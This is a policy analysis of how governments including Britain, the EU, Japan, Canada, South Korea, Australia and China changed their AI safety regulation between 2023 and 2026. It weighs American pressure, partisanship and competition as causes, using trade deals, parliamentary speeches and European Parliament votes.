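On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and asked the governor general to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session, and any government bill that has not passed dies. Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that such a bill can come back only if someone reintroduces it and it passes through every stage again.

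We can infer almost nothing about Canada's attitude to AI safety from AIDA's death. The bill died because Trudeau prorogued Parliament to give his party time to choose a new leader, and bills on online harm and cybersecurity died the same day. It was a coincidence that this happened in January 2025, the month Trump revoked Biden's order.

The bill was already in trouble, though, and Parliament might never have passed it even with more time. After two and a half years, a committee was still going through it clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that many people objected to the lack of consultation before the government proposed it.

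### The decision not to bring it back

Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March 2025 and won an election the next month. He appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. In June Solomon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI, and that AIDA would not return in its old form. The same month Carney hosted the G7 summit that produced the statement on prosperity.

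Carney's Liberals chose not to revive AIDA or write a shorter bill on frontier models alone. The party had revived a dead bill before. Mondaq's *Prorogation's Digital Impact* notes that its online harms bill of 2024 was a second attempt, after the first died in 2021. Carney lacked a majority, but so did Trudeau when he proposed AIDA.

The retreat therefore dates from the middle of 2025, under the same governing party as in 2022. By then Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of annexing it. Carney needed sources of growth other than trade with the United States, and he had reason to avoid new quarrels with Washington. Both motives lead to the same AI policy, so the Canadian case can help rule out party as the cause but does not help us choose between the other two explanations.

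Trudeau's government founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Carney's government kept it and agreed on its partnership with Britain's institute. In 2026, CERRE still placed Canada among the countries that prefer voluntary rules and international coordination. That coordination has since become more active. By November 2026, the digital ministers of the G7, which includes Canada, had again discussed the safety of frontier AI, and their chair had raised the option of a high-level expert group in a statement.

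### South Korea kept its law

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, had declared martial law and been impeached earlier that month. The ruling and opposition parties still agreed on the Act, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Lee Jae Myung of the centre-left Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, and his government brought the law into force on schedule on 22 January 2026.

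Koreans had recent experience of harm from AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes fake pictures of Lee bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong and a 2024 scandal over AI-made sexual images, mostly of minors.

South Korea's law requires companies to label AI-generated content, and the largest foreign ones must appoint a representative in the country. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power face extra safety requirements. The EU also applies a computing threshold to general-purpose models, although The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* contrasts the Korean approach with a European focus on how people use AI. The laws differ mainly in their penalties. Korea can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,400) for failing to label content, whereas the EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its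 worldwide revenue.

The government will also not investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in exceptional cases. The International Trade Administration, an American government agency, describes its approach as "minimum regulation". Start-ups had complained that the Act's wording was vague. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* reports that Lee sympathised and told officials to ensure small companies had enough support. In February 2026 the ministry planned to set up a task force to consider changes to the Act, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*.

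South Korea put a new AI law into effect a year into Trump's term and did not retreat in the way that Britain or Canada did. It depends on the United States for its defence and on exports for much of its income, so by most accounts it should have been under strong pressure to retreat. A conservative president's party helped to pass the law and a centre-left president postponed the fines, the reverse of what the left-right explanation predicts.

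### Australia dropped its guardrails

In September 2024, Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for general-purpose models and AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In December 2025 it published a National AI Plan without them, arguing that existing law was good enough, with minor changes where necessary. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall call this a "major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025).

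A lack of votes is an unlikely explanation. Labor had increased its lower-house majority in May 2025, and it could pass a bill in the Senate with the Greens, who favour stricter rules for technology companies.

Investment is a better explanation. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* notes that the plan is meant to make Australia more attractive to investors, and Goldenfein and colleagues think avoiding big legal changes makes sense given the plan's main aim. The plan came more than a year after Trump's election, and it is hard to tell from the timing alone how much he influenced it.

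The Australian government announced an AI safety institute a week before it dropped the mandatory guardrails. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* says the institute will test advanced systems and help existing regulators respond to risks. It has A$30 million in funding but no mandatory guardrails to support. This left Australia in the same position as Britain under Sunak, with an institute to study AI risks but no special duties for the companies that create them.

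### China tightened and promoted at once

China's leaders have promoted AI since a national plan in 2017. Their 2025 "AI Plus" initiative, which is included in the current five-year plan, aims to spread the technology throughout the economy. If competition alone made governments loosen their rules, China should have been loosening its rules too, as it did in 2023 when it softened its draft rules on generative AI.

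Since then China has added many rules. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. A month later, lawmakers added the first article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article supports research and development but also covers ethics and risk monitoring, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). Rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, counts three new sets of measures that month, on ethics, AI agents and human-like AI.

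Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls China's approach "small-incision", meaning that regulators write a narrow rule for each new problem. China still has no general AI law, although members of the national legislature proposed one in June 2025.

Most of these rules protect users or public order, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to control what chatbots tell people. The rules are weak evidence about frontier AI safety, because China never had a duty like the one Biden imposed that it could then drop. But they show that a government competing in the AI race can still add rules where it feels threatened, so competition does not push every kind of regulation in the same direction.

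### Nine governments compared

As in the EU, how far a rule had got by January 2025 seems to predict what happened to it better than which party was in power. South Korea had passed its law and kept it, postponing only the fines, which had not begun. Britain had a promise, Japan a draft, Canada a bill and Australia a proposal, and all four countries dropped them or let them lapse. Biden's order is the exception because it was in force, but it was not a statute.

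This may overstate how much a statute protects a rule. Countries where both main parties want a law pass it sooner and are slower to abandon it, so South Korea's law may have survived because both parties supported it.

There is little here to suggest that left-wing governments held firmer. The British and Australian Labour parties and Canada's Liberals all dropped plans for binding rules, while Japan's conservatives are the ones now writing penalties. (Their opponents might have done less still, which a comparison of governments in power cannot show.)

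The table covers changes from 2023 to 2026. "First movement" means the first clear step away from duties that a government had planned or adopted.

| Government | Governing party | Official language | Safety institute | Bills dropped or delayed | Existing law loosened | New law passed | First movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Democrats, then Republicans from January 2025 | From risk to dominance | Renamed; still tests models | No major bill close to passing | Biden's order revoked | None on frontier models | January 2025 |
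| Britain | Conservatives, then Labour from July 2024 | From safety to growth and security; alarm again in 2026 | Renamed; narrower focus | Testing bill delayed, then lapsed | No | No frontier law; cyber amendment pending | Winter 2024–25 |
| France | Macron's centrists, later with conservatives | From regulation to investment | Founded in 2025 | Opposed EU duties for foundation models | Through the EU | Through the EU | November 2023 |
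| European Commission | President from the centre-right | Competitiveness beside safety | AI Office gained powers | Liability directive withdrawn; high-risk duties delayed | Yes, modestly | Ban on "nudifier" tools | February 2025 |
| Japan | Liberal Democrats (conservative) | Growth, with more on security from 2026 | Expansion planned | Frontier rules dropped; a similar bill now in draft | No | Promotion Act, without penalties | December 2024 |
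| Canada | Liberals | From risk to adoption | Kept | AIDA died, then not revived | No | None on frontier models by early 2026 | Mid-2025 (bill died in January) |
| South Korea | Conservatives, then centre-left Democrats from June 2025 | Growth and trust together | Kept, with a basis in law | Fines postponed | No | Basic Act, with safety duties | By January 2026, for fines only |
| Australia | Labor | From guardrails to investment | Announced in November 2025 | Mandatory guardrails dropped | No | No | December 2025 |
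| China | Communist Party | Promotion and control together | No single equivalent | General AI law proposed but not passed | No | Several narrow rules | 2023, when it softened draft rules; tightening since |

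## Did other governments follow Washington?

American influence could explain the retreat even though the governments abroad came from different parties, because Trump could threaten Labour ministers in London as easily as conservatives in Tokyo. Testing this explanation requires evidence of what American officials asked for, when they asked, and what other governments did next.

Washington could have influenced them in three ways, and each should leave different traces:

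- Direct pressure, where American officials demand a change and threaten a penalty. The clearest confirmation would be a dated demand about a particular AI rule, followed by a change to that rule.
- Example, where other governments copy American policy because it looks successful or respectable. They would borrow American arguments even when they had nothing to fear.
- Lost cover, where a rule becomes costlier to impose because the largest market no longer has one. Officials would worry about losing companies and investment without any American asking them for anything, and small markets would worry most.

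### Threats and lobbying

Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules in general before his officials objected to AI rules in particular. He promised tariffs against foreign taxes, fines and other burdens that fell unfairly on American companies in the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), a memorandum of 21 February. He told officials to consider any regulation that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of those companies, wording that would cover a duty to test AI models before release. But the memorandum does not mention AI, and his specific complaints were about digital services taxes in Britain, France, Canada and elsewhere, and about British and European rules on online speech.

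The US Trade Representative's yearly report on foreign trade barriers, published at the end of March, listed the AI Act. NetChoice's *Trump’s USTR Puts America First* (2025), a comparison by a technology industry group, notes that the entry was new. The entries for Britain and Canada dealt with online safety, streaming and data. Neither country had much AI law to object to, since Britain had only promised legislation and Canada's bill had died in January.

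Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* reported that in April the American mission in Brussels had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the code of practice for general-purpose models in its existing form. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. This is the best test of direct pressure, because the demand was about frontier AI and has a known date. The pressure mostly failed. Within days, Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported the Commission's refusal. The Commission published the code in July, about two months late, and the legal duties behind it began in August as planned.

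The code had already been weakened in one respect before the letter arrived. Earlier drafts required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks of large-scale discrimination and threats to democracy, but the third draft, in March, made this optional. Fortune (2025) published a protest from lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act. One of them, Brando Benifei, attributed the change to American pressure and thought it naive to give way, because for the Trump administration "it would never be enough". His suspicion is reasonable, since many Republicans regard these subjects as left-wing politics presented as safety. But American companies were also lobbying against the code, and they wanted less testing of every kind.

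Pressure from American companies often can't be separated from pressure from their government. Joel Kaplan of Meta said in February that the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure officials understood its experience in Europe. Trump's memorandum ordered the trade representative to set up a process for companies to report foreign rules that hurt them. A complaint that an American diplomat made to a European minister might therefore have come from Meta. Yet an EU official told Euronews (2025) in May that American companies' attitude to the code had not changed since Trump took office.

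The strongest evidence that Washington influenced the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to the AI Act, is a leak from a senior EU official. Shortly before the Commission proposed the package in November 2025, the official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act, according to The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). Other outlets repeated the story, but its only source is this one unnamed official, who spoke to the Financial Times. "Engaging" might also mean anything from negotiating the text to just listening.

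### What the trade deals contain

If Washington had offered lower tariffs in exchange for changes to AI rules, the trade deals would be the most likely place to find evidence of it. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), from August, commits the Commission to softening or more flexibly applying the EU's rules on deforestation, its carbon charge on imports and two directives on corporate sustainability, but it doesn't list the AI Act among these laws. The EU also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the only specific concession was not to make online services pay for the network traffic they cause. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

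Two facts count against the possibility that the two sides privately agreed on something too embarrassing to publish. They were open about the green laws, which were also sensitive, and American officials did not act as if they already had what they wanted. Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reported that on 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed to loosen the AI Act, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was still offering a "cool steel and aluminum deal" in return for weaker technology rules. The American tariff on European steel was 50 per cent. Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reported the same day that Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, had replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation".

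Britain's deal does refer to AI policy. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, signed on 18 September 2025, the two governments said they intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". The promise is not binding, and Britain had been calling its approach "pro-innovation" since 2023. Kyle had just left his post, and his plan for compulsory testing was lapsing. The agreement may have discouraged a later minister from reviving the plan. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought it could shape British law. But the agreement came too late to explain why ministers delayed the bill the previous winter.

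The United States did have leverage over Britain, because the technology agreement would take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. In December, Washington paused the agreement, citing digital regulation and food standards, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). Britain had just confirmed that it would keep its digital services tax. A British official quoted in City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* called the pause "hardball negotiating" and said, "We'll stand our ground." The tax raises about £800 million a year, mostly from American companies, so giving it up would have noticeably reduced government revenue, while dropping an AI bill that did not yet exist cost the Treasury nothing.

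Japan signed a similar agreement on 28 October 2025. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), published in the World and Japan Database, has the same phrase about pro-innovation frameworks and adds that the two countries' AI institutes would be "refocusing" their partnership on promoting innovation. The White House also used that word for the British deal in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), but it is not in the text Britain signed. At least on paper, Japan accepted a more American view than Britain did of what a safety institute is for.

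Japan's later actions suggest the promise had little force. Within two months, its ruling party called for a stronger institute modelled on Britain's, and by November 2026 the government was drafting penalties for frontier developers. South Korea signed a deal in the same week as Japan. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presented both deals as a way to "align regulatory and standards approaches", but Korea still brought its AI law into force three months later.

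Canada signed no comparable deal in 2025, but it did yield to U.S. pressure over its digital services tax. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June, and Mark Carney's government dropped it within days. Nothing similar happened with an AI rule in any of these countries.

### Vance in Paris

In his speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, JD Vance offered other governments an example to follow and attached a threat to it. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would help established companies and paralyse a promising technology. He said the United States would probably attract over half of the world's AI spending in 2028, and credited its open regulation. He invited other countries to "follow that model, if it makes sense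 for your nations".

Then he said that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He singled out the EU's laws on data protection and online content.

Vance also said he was glad to find a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the summit's conversations, which suggests that it predated his speech. The day before, Macron had told the summit that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, so Macron may have had the United States in mind, but he had been arguing for lighter rules since 2023.

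Vance's speech came too late to influence two decisions that looked like responses to it. The Commission announced the end of the AI Liability Directive one day after the speech, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*. It made the announcement in an annual work programme, which takes much longer than a day to prepare. Britain renamed its institute later that week, but could hardly have redesigned it in three days. Both governments already knew what Trump thought of regulation, so they might still have acted with him in mind.

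Kyle's language resembled Vance's. He said the changes to the institute would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Invezz's *Lockstep with US*. But the growth plan Starmer had adopted a month earlier made the same case, so Kyle did not need to borrow it from Vance. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, but this was only partly true, because it had previously invited research proposals on bias and the manipulation of public opinion. Britain's removal of those subjects is the closest match to American policy and the most likely case of imitation.

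### The cost of regulating alone

While Biden's order was in force, the largest developers had to report their test results to the American government, so a similar requirement in Britain or Japan would have added little to their work. After Trump revoked the order, a minister who wanted such a requirement had to explain why companies should do something abroad that they did not have to do at home.

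Japan offers the best evidence that governments retreated because they lost the cover of regulation abroad. That regulation had been part of the case for Japan's proposed frontier AI bill, and Habuka lists loosening abroad among the reasons a government panel dropped the idea in December 2024. Trump had won the election by then, but he was not yet president and had not threatened Japan over digital rules. Direct pressure can therefore hardly explain the decision, and neither can the example of policies he had yet to adopt.

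The evidence from Britain is similar. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported in February 2025 that ministers hesitated to regulate because regulation might discourage investment, particularly from American technology companies. In 2026 they also worried about losing access to American models. A government can have both fears even if Washington never threatens it.

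Small markets should be the most sensitive to losing Washington's political cover, because companies can most easily do without them. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia all gave up plans for binding rules, while the EU, with about 450 million people, kept its duties for frontier developers. But the EU was the only one of the five with a law already in force, which could explain the difference equally well. South Korea also kept its law, although its market is smaller than Britain's.

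Even under Biden, a government that relied on American AI rules to justify its own was taking a risk, because the American rules rested on an executive order that the next president could revoke.

### Which moves came before the pressure?

The moves are grouped by whether they came before, between or after two dates. The first is 5 November 2024, when Trump won the election. The second is 23 January 2025, when he told the World Economic Forum that European fines on American technology companies were "a form of taxation". He was not talking about AI, so counting American pressure from that day is a generous assumption in favour of the American influence explanation.

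| Government | Before the election | Between election and first pressure | After the first pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Opposed duties for foundation models, November 2023 | No clear move | Promised simpler EU rules, February 2025 |
| European Union | Commission ordered Draghi's report on competitiveness, September 2023 | Leaders called for a "simplification revolution", November 2024 | Liability directive withdrawn, February 2025; omnibus proposed, November 2025 |
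| Britain | Left the AI bill out of its programme and ordered a growth plan, July 2024 | Testing bill missed its Christmas target; growth plan adopted, January 2025 | Institute renamed, February 2025; bill delayed again, June 2025 |
| Japan | Prime minister promised a business-friendly law, August 2024 | Panel dropped frontier rules, December 2024 | Promotion Act passed, May 2025 |
| Canada | None | Bill died when Parliament closed, January 2025 | Decision not to revive it, June 2025 |
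| Australia | None | None | Guardrails dropped, December 2025 |
| South Korea | None | None; passed its AI law | Fines postponed, by January 2026 |

France's change of position is the clearest early move. It came a year before Trump's election, while the American government was adding duties for developers. The Commission's concern with competitiveness is almost as old. aicentral's *Becoming Ungovernable* traces the omnibus to Draghi's report and to the "simplification revolution" that EU leaders called for in Budapest. They made that call three days after Trump won, too soon for his victory to have prompted it.

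Governments can also respond to a change in Washington before it happens. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, and Trump had a good chance of winning, so cautious ministers in Japan or Britain might have started hedging that summer. This weakens the evidence from those countries' early moves, but not from France's, which came in November 2023, when hardly any government was planning its AI policy around Trump's return.

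The early start is therefore evidence that Washington did not start the retreat, at least in Europe. It is much weaker evidence on whether Washington made the retreat faster or larger. France lost the argument in 2023, and without Trump the EU might have left the AI Act as it was, or postponed the high-risk duties for a few months and kept the liability directive.

Most of the early moves were also only statements or requests for advice, while the legal changes came after Trump took office. This is weak evidence that Trump sped up the retreat, because speeches usually come before laws and the order would probably have been the same under a Democratic president. Britain provides better evidence. In November 2024 Kyle was still promising a testing law within a year, but by February the government was putting it off. The growth plan was already under way when he made the promise, so it cannot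 fully explain the delay.

Direct pressure from Washington does not explain how far governments retreated. Roughly speaking, those under the most pressure retreated least. The EU faced the trade report, the letter about the code and Lutnick's offer, yet it hardly changed its duties for frontier models. Australia dropped its whole plan, even though the United States had less of a quarrel with it because it sells more to Australia than it buys. In the same month, Australia banned children under 16 from social media, most of it run by American companies, so it does not seem to have been afraid of annoying Washington.

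American officials may have aimed at the strictest rules, which were also the hardest to remove. In that case, the EU's resistance would be a poor guide to how a weaker government would have responded. Still, the pattern counts somewhat against the view that threats were the main cause.

### Denials and excuses

Governments deny that they gave in. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, said in February 2025 that the liability directive had to be withdrawn because Europe needed less bureaucracy to compete. In April she told members of the European Parliament that it would not have produced uniform rules across Europe (Kroet, 2025). According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, a Commission official blamed difficulties with the proposal itself. These reasons are compatible, but the change of emphasis makes them less convincing.

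The denials are weak evidence. Mügge and Saari point out that Brussels would lose credibility with every other great power if it admitted yielding to Washington, so officials would deny yielding whether or not they had.

Critics with no reason to protect the Commission are more informative. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member of the European Parliament who wanted the directive, told IAPP that the Commission had caved in to industry lobbyists. He could have embarrassed the Commission more by blaming Trump. That February, the centre-right, the liberals and the nationalist Patriots group had all rejected the proposal in one parliamentary committee, which supports the Commission's statement that it saw no prospect of agreement.

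Officials can also exaggerate American pressure. A minister who never much liked a bill can tell disappointed colleagues that Trump has made it impossible, and so stay on good terms with them. This is another reason to be careful with the unnamed Labour sources who blamed Washington for the delay to the AI bill. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, also suspected Washington was to blame and raised it with the science minister. A spokesperson for the technology department said the government still intended to legislate, was refining its proposals to encourage innovation and investment, and would hold a public consultation.

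Some politicians openly agreed with the Americans. After meeting Lutnick in Brussels, the German economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said that Berlin was also critical of European digital rules and wanted lighter ones so that German industry could use AI, according to European Newsroom. Dozens of European companies had also asked for a two-year halt to the AI Act, The Express Tribune reported. When a government's own ministers and companies want what Washington demands, the demand may affect when the government acts but not what it decides.

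### How many separate decisions?

The five governments usually listed as having retreated from AI safety (Britain, France, Japan, Canada and the European Commission) did not decide independently. France and the Commission both began to retreat before Trump's election, but France helps to make EU law and they shared a worry about falling behind, so their decisions count as little more than one. Britain and Canada made their main moves after the election, facing the same president and tariffs, so their decisions are also close to one. Japan had begun to hesitate before the election but decided after it, partly because of American policy.

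That makes two independent decisions, or three if Japan counts separately. In the made-up example, where five independent turns favoured shared pressures over purely domestic causes by 525 to 1, two would favour them by about 12 to 1 and three by about 43 to 1. This is still good evidence against purely domestic causes. It is much weaker evidence that the shared pressure was something other than Trump, because only the European decision clearly began without him.

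## Do left and right parties disagree about AI in parliament?

Parliamentary speeches and votes are a better place to look for a divide between left and right than comparisons of governments, because they also record what opposition parties want.

The widest evidence on speeches comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, dating from January 2023 to April 2026. The parliaments include those of the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Canada and Australia, but not those of South Korea or China. The study covers only the 5,317 speeches, about one in 285, that concern AI and work.

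Hibbs's partisan theory, applied to AI, predicts that left and right parties will disagree more about jobs than about catastrophic risks, so the left-right explanation is more likely to hold for jobs.

### How the researchers sorted the speeches

Chueri and Törnberg first searched for words related to AI, automation and algorithms in each parliament's language, which gave them 19,411 speeches. They searched broadly on purpose, because they could discard an irrelevant speech later but could not recover one they had missed. They then gave the speeches to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, with instructions to pick out those that connected AI to matters such as jobs, skills, pay, productivity or control over workers. The model received each speech in its original language, without the speaker's party or any hint of what the researchers expected to find. (Some speeches give the party away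 all the same.)

For each speech on AI and work, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both. It also recorded up to two of these responses:

- enabling and investing, such as money for infrastructure or help for firms that adopt AI;
- regulation and restriction, such as safeguards, bans, or a say for workers in how employers use AI;
- training;
- compensation, such as unemployment benefits or shorter working hours.

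To check the model, the lead human coder labelled 538 speeches by hand. The coder and the model agreed on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.947 out of 1. The model's F1 score, which falls when it misses a label or adds a wrong one, was 0.893 for threat and opportunity and 0.878 for the responses. A second person checked 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 per cent, with a kappa of 0.679. The labels are good enough to show large differences between parties, but they are less reliable evidence of small ones.

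The researchers then sorted parties into seven families, from the radical left to the radical right. For each party in each country and year, they counted the speeches with a given label and estimated the probability *p* of that label as

logit(*p*) = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). The country term is there because national debates differ. Spanish speakers described AI as a threat more often than Canadian ones did, so a family with many Spanish speeches would otherwise look more fearful than it is. The term for the individual party stops one talkative party from standing in for its whole family.

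### Threat on the left, opportunity on the right

Party families discussed AI and work about equally often but described it very differently. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat, and fewer than one in three described an opportunity. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right described an opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches and a threat in about a third. Greens described threats more often than opportunities, while social democrats mentioned both about equally.

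The radical right's optimism is the most surprising of these results. Earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for radical right parties, so these parties had a reason to campaign against AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that they find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about rules for employers.

Enabling and investing made up 55.2 per cent of the responses speakers proposed. Regulation and restriction accounted for 21.8 per cent, training for 20.6 per cent and compensation for 2.3 per cent. Regulation was the most common response only on the radical left. Greens proposed regulation and enabling about equally often, and social democrats leaned towards enabling.

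The social democrats hold a middle position overall, but their speakers disagree with one another. Those who described AI as a threat generally wanted rules, and those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. A British Labour speaker in 2025 accepted that AI would displace workers and emphasised free training for them. An Australian Labor speaker in 2026 called for tighter limits or safeguards, months after the Labor government had dropped its mandatory guardrails. Speeches by a party's members in parliament can therefore be a poor guide to what its ministers do.

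### Rules about work are not rules about safety

Hardly any of this evidence concerns AI safety policy directly. Chueri and Törnberg grouped the calls for regulation by topic. The largest group, 36.1 per cent, concerned copyright, creative work and the media. Another 27.2 per cent concerned protection against job losses, and 13 per cent covered algorithms that manage workers, platform work and human oversight. The remaining 23.7 per cent called for regulation compatible with innovation, so the modest total for regulation includes some members who wanted light regulation. The results would not include a member who asked the government to test whether frontier models could help with biological weapons but never mentioned jobs.

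A government can both enable AI and make it safer, for example by paying for data centres and requiring their users to test the models they train there. "Threat" content is also an imprecise measure of concern about safety, because 14.8 per cent of it was about falling behind in the AI economy, a worry that usually leads to calls for more AI.

The study is also better at comparing parties than at dating the retreat. Its year term absorbs any movement that all parties shared in a given year, which would include a common turn towards growth in 2025. However, the researchers found that the share of speeches mentioning AI or related technology rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18 to 33.8 per cent.

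### Does holding office change what parties say?

Chueri and Törnberg ran a separate comparison of parties in government and in opposition, adjusting for party family, country and year. Governing parties were somewhat more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and to propose enabling it, while opposition parties were more likely to describe it as a threat and to propose regulating it. The two groups hardly differed on training. Ideology still mattered more than being in government, since the radical left continued to differ greatly from all the other parties.

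The researchers point to the responsibilities of government. Ministers answer for economic growth, run public services that might save money with AI, and have national strategies to defend. This explanation resembles Lindblom's argument about governments and investors, and would help explain why Labour was more willing to promise a testing law before it took power than to pass one afterwards.

There are more mundane explanations for the difference between governing and opposition parties. Part of an opposition party's job is to find fault, so it would probably emphasize the risks of anything a minister announced. Selection is a harder problem, because this second comparison adjusts for a party's family but does not follow individual parties as they enter or leave office. Suppose pragmatic social democrats tend to like AI and also tend to win elections. Governing social democrats would then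 sound friendlier to AI than those in opposition, even if being in office had not changed anyone's views. The researchers present the difference as an association and do not claim that being in office causes it.

Japan is a warning against making too much of office, since its Liberal Democrats were in government throughout their changes of mind about penalties.

### How the European Parliament voted on the omnibus

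A vote commits a politician more than a speech does. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to approve the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and banned "nudifier" tools. An earlier version had passed on 26 March by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

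The table lists the political groups roughly from left to right. The March figures come from the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), and the June figures from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The last column, from EUmatrix's *Plenary Voting Analysis*, gives the share of all recorded votes from the 2024 election to March 2026 in which each group was on the winning side.

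| Group | For, March | For, June | Against, June | Abstained, June | Usually wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 24% | 20% | 76% | 5% | 58.5% |
| Greens | 79% | 76% | 4% | 20% | 73.4% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 95% | 88% | 3% | 9% | 85.2% |
| Renew (liberals) | 83% | 84% | 0% | 16% | 90.6% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 100% | 99% | 0% | 1% | 94% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 100% | 17% | 0% | 83% | 51.9% |
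| Patriots for Europe | 100% | 26% | 8% | 66% | 38.3% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 93% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |

Support in the June vote was highest in the political centre and fell sharply towards both ends of the left-right spectrum. The four groups that mostly voted yes are also the four that win votes most often, whatever the subject. The result therefore partly reflects whether a group belongs to the usual majority, which has little to do with AI.

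### Why the right abstained

Of the 174 abstentions, 135 came from the three groups to the right of the People's Party. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, announced his group's abstention because the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI. The Patriots and the Sovereign Nations group also thought it did not go far enough, so most of the abstentions do not seem to reflect doubts about weakening the AI Act. Renew shared this view of the text but mostly voted for it.

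These groups had been almost unanimous in favour in March, when they cast 182 votes for the text. In June they cast only 33, a fall of 149. The total in favour fell by 146, so all the other members together cast three more votes for the June text than for the March one.

Parliament's March version would have allowed lighter duties for AI in many products that other safety laws already cover, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys. After negotiations with national governments, the final version removed only machinery from the Act's main rules, so the right lost much of the loosening it had voted for.

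In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, the ECR Group called even the earlier compromise "a necessary but insufficient step" and accused the People's Party and Renew of talking about deregulation without voting for it. The group objected that the final text was too cautious, gave businesses little relief and risked concentrating more power in the Commission, though this last objection is more about who governs Europe than about AI.

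The right-wing groups could also abstain to show their disappointment without endangering the delay that businesses wanted. The responsible committees had already approved the agreement by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026), so everyone knew it would pass.

### What a vote in favour meant

A vote in favour is also hard to interpret, because members had to accept or reject the delay and the ban together. The ban was popular after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Greens and The Left had nearly the same opinion of the omnibus. In the debate, both said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the AI Act, and both welcomed the ban. But 76 per cent of the Greens voted for the text, while 76 per cent of The Left voted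 against it.

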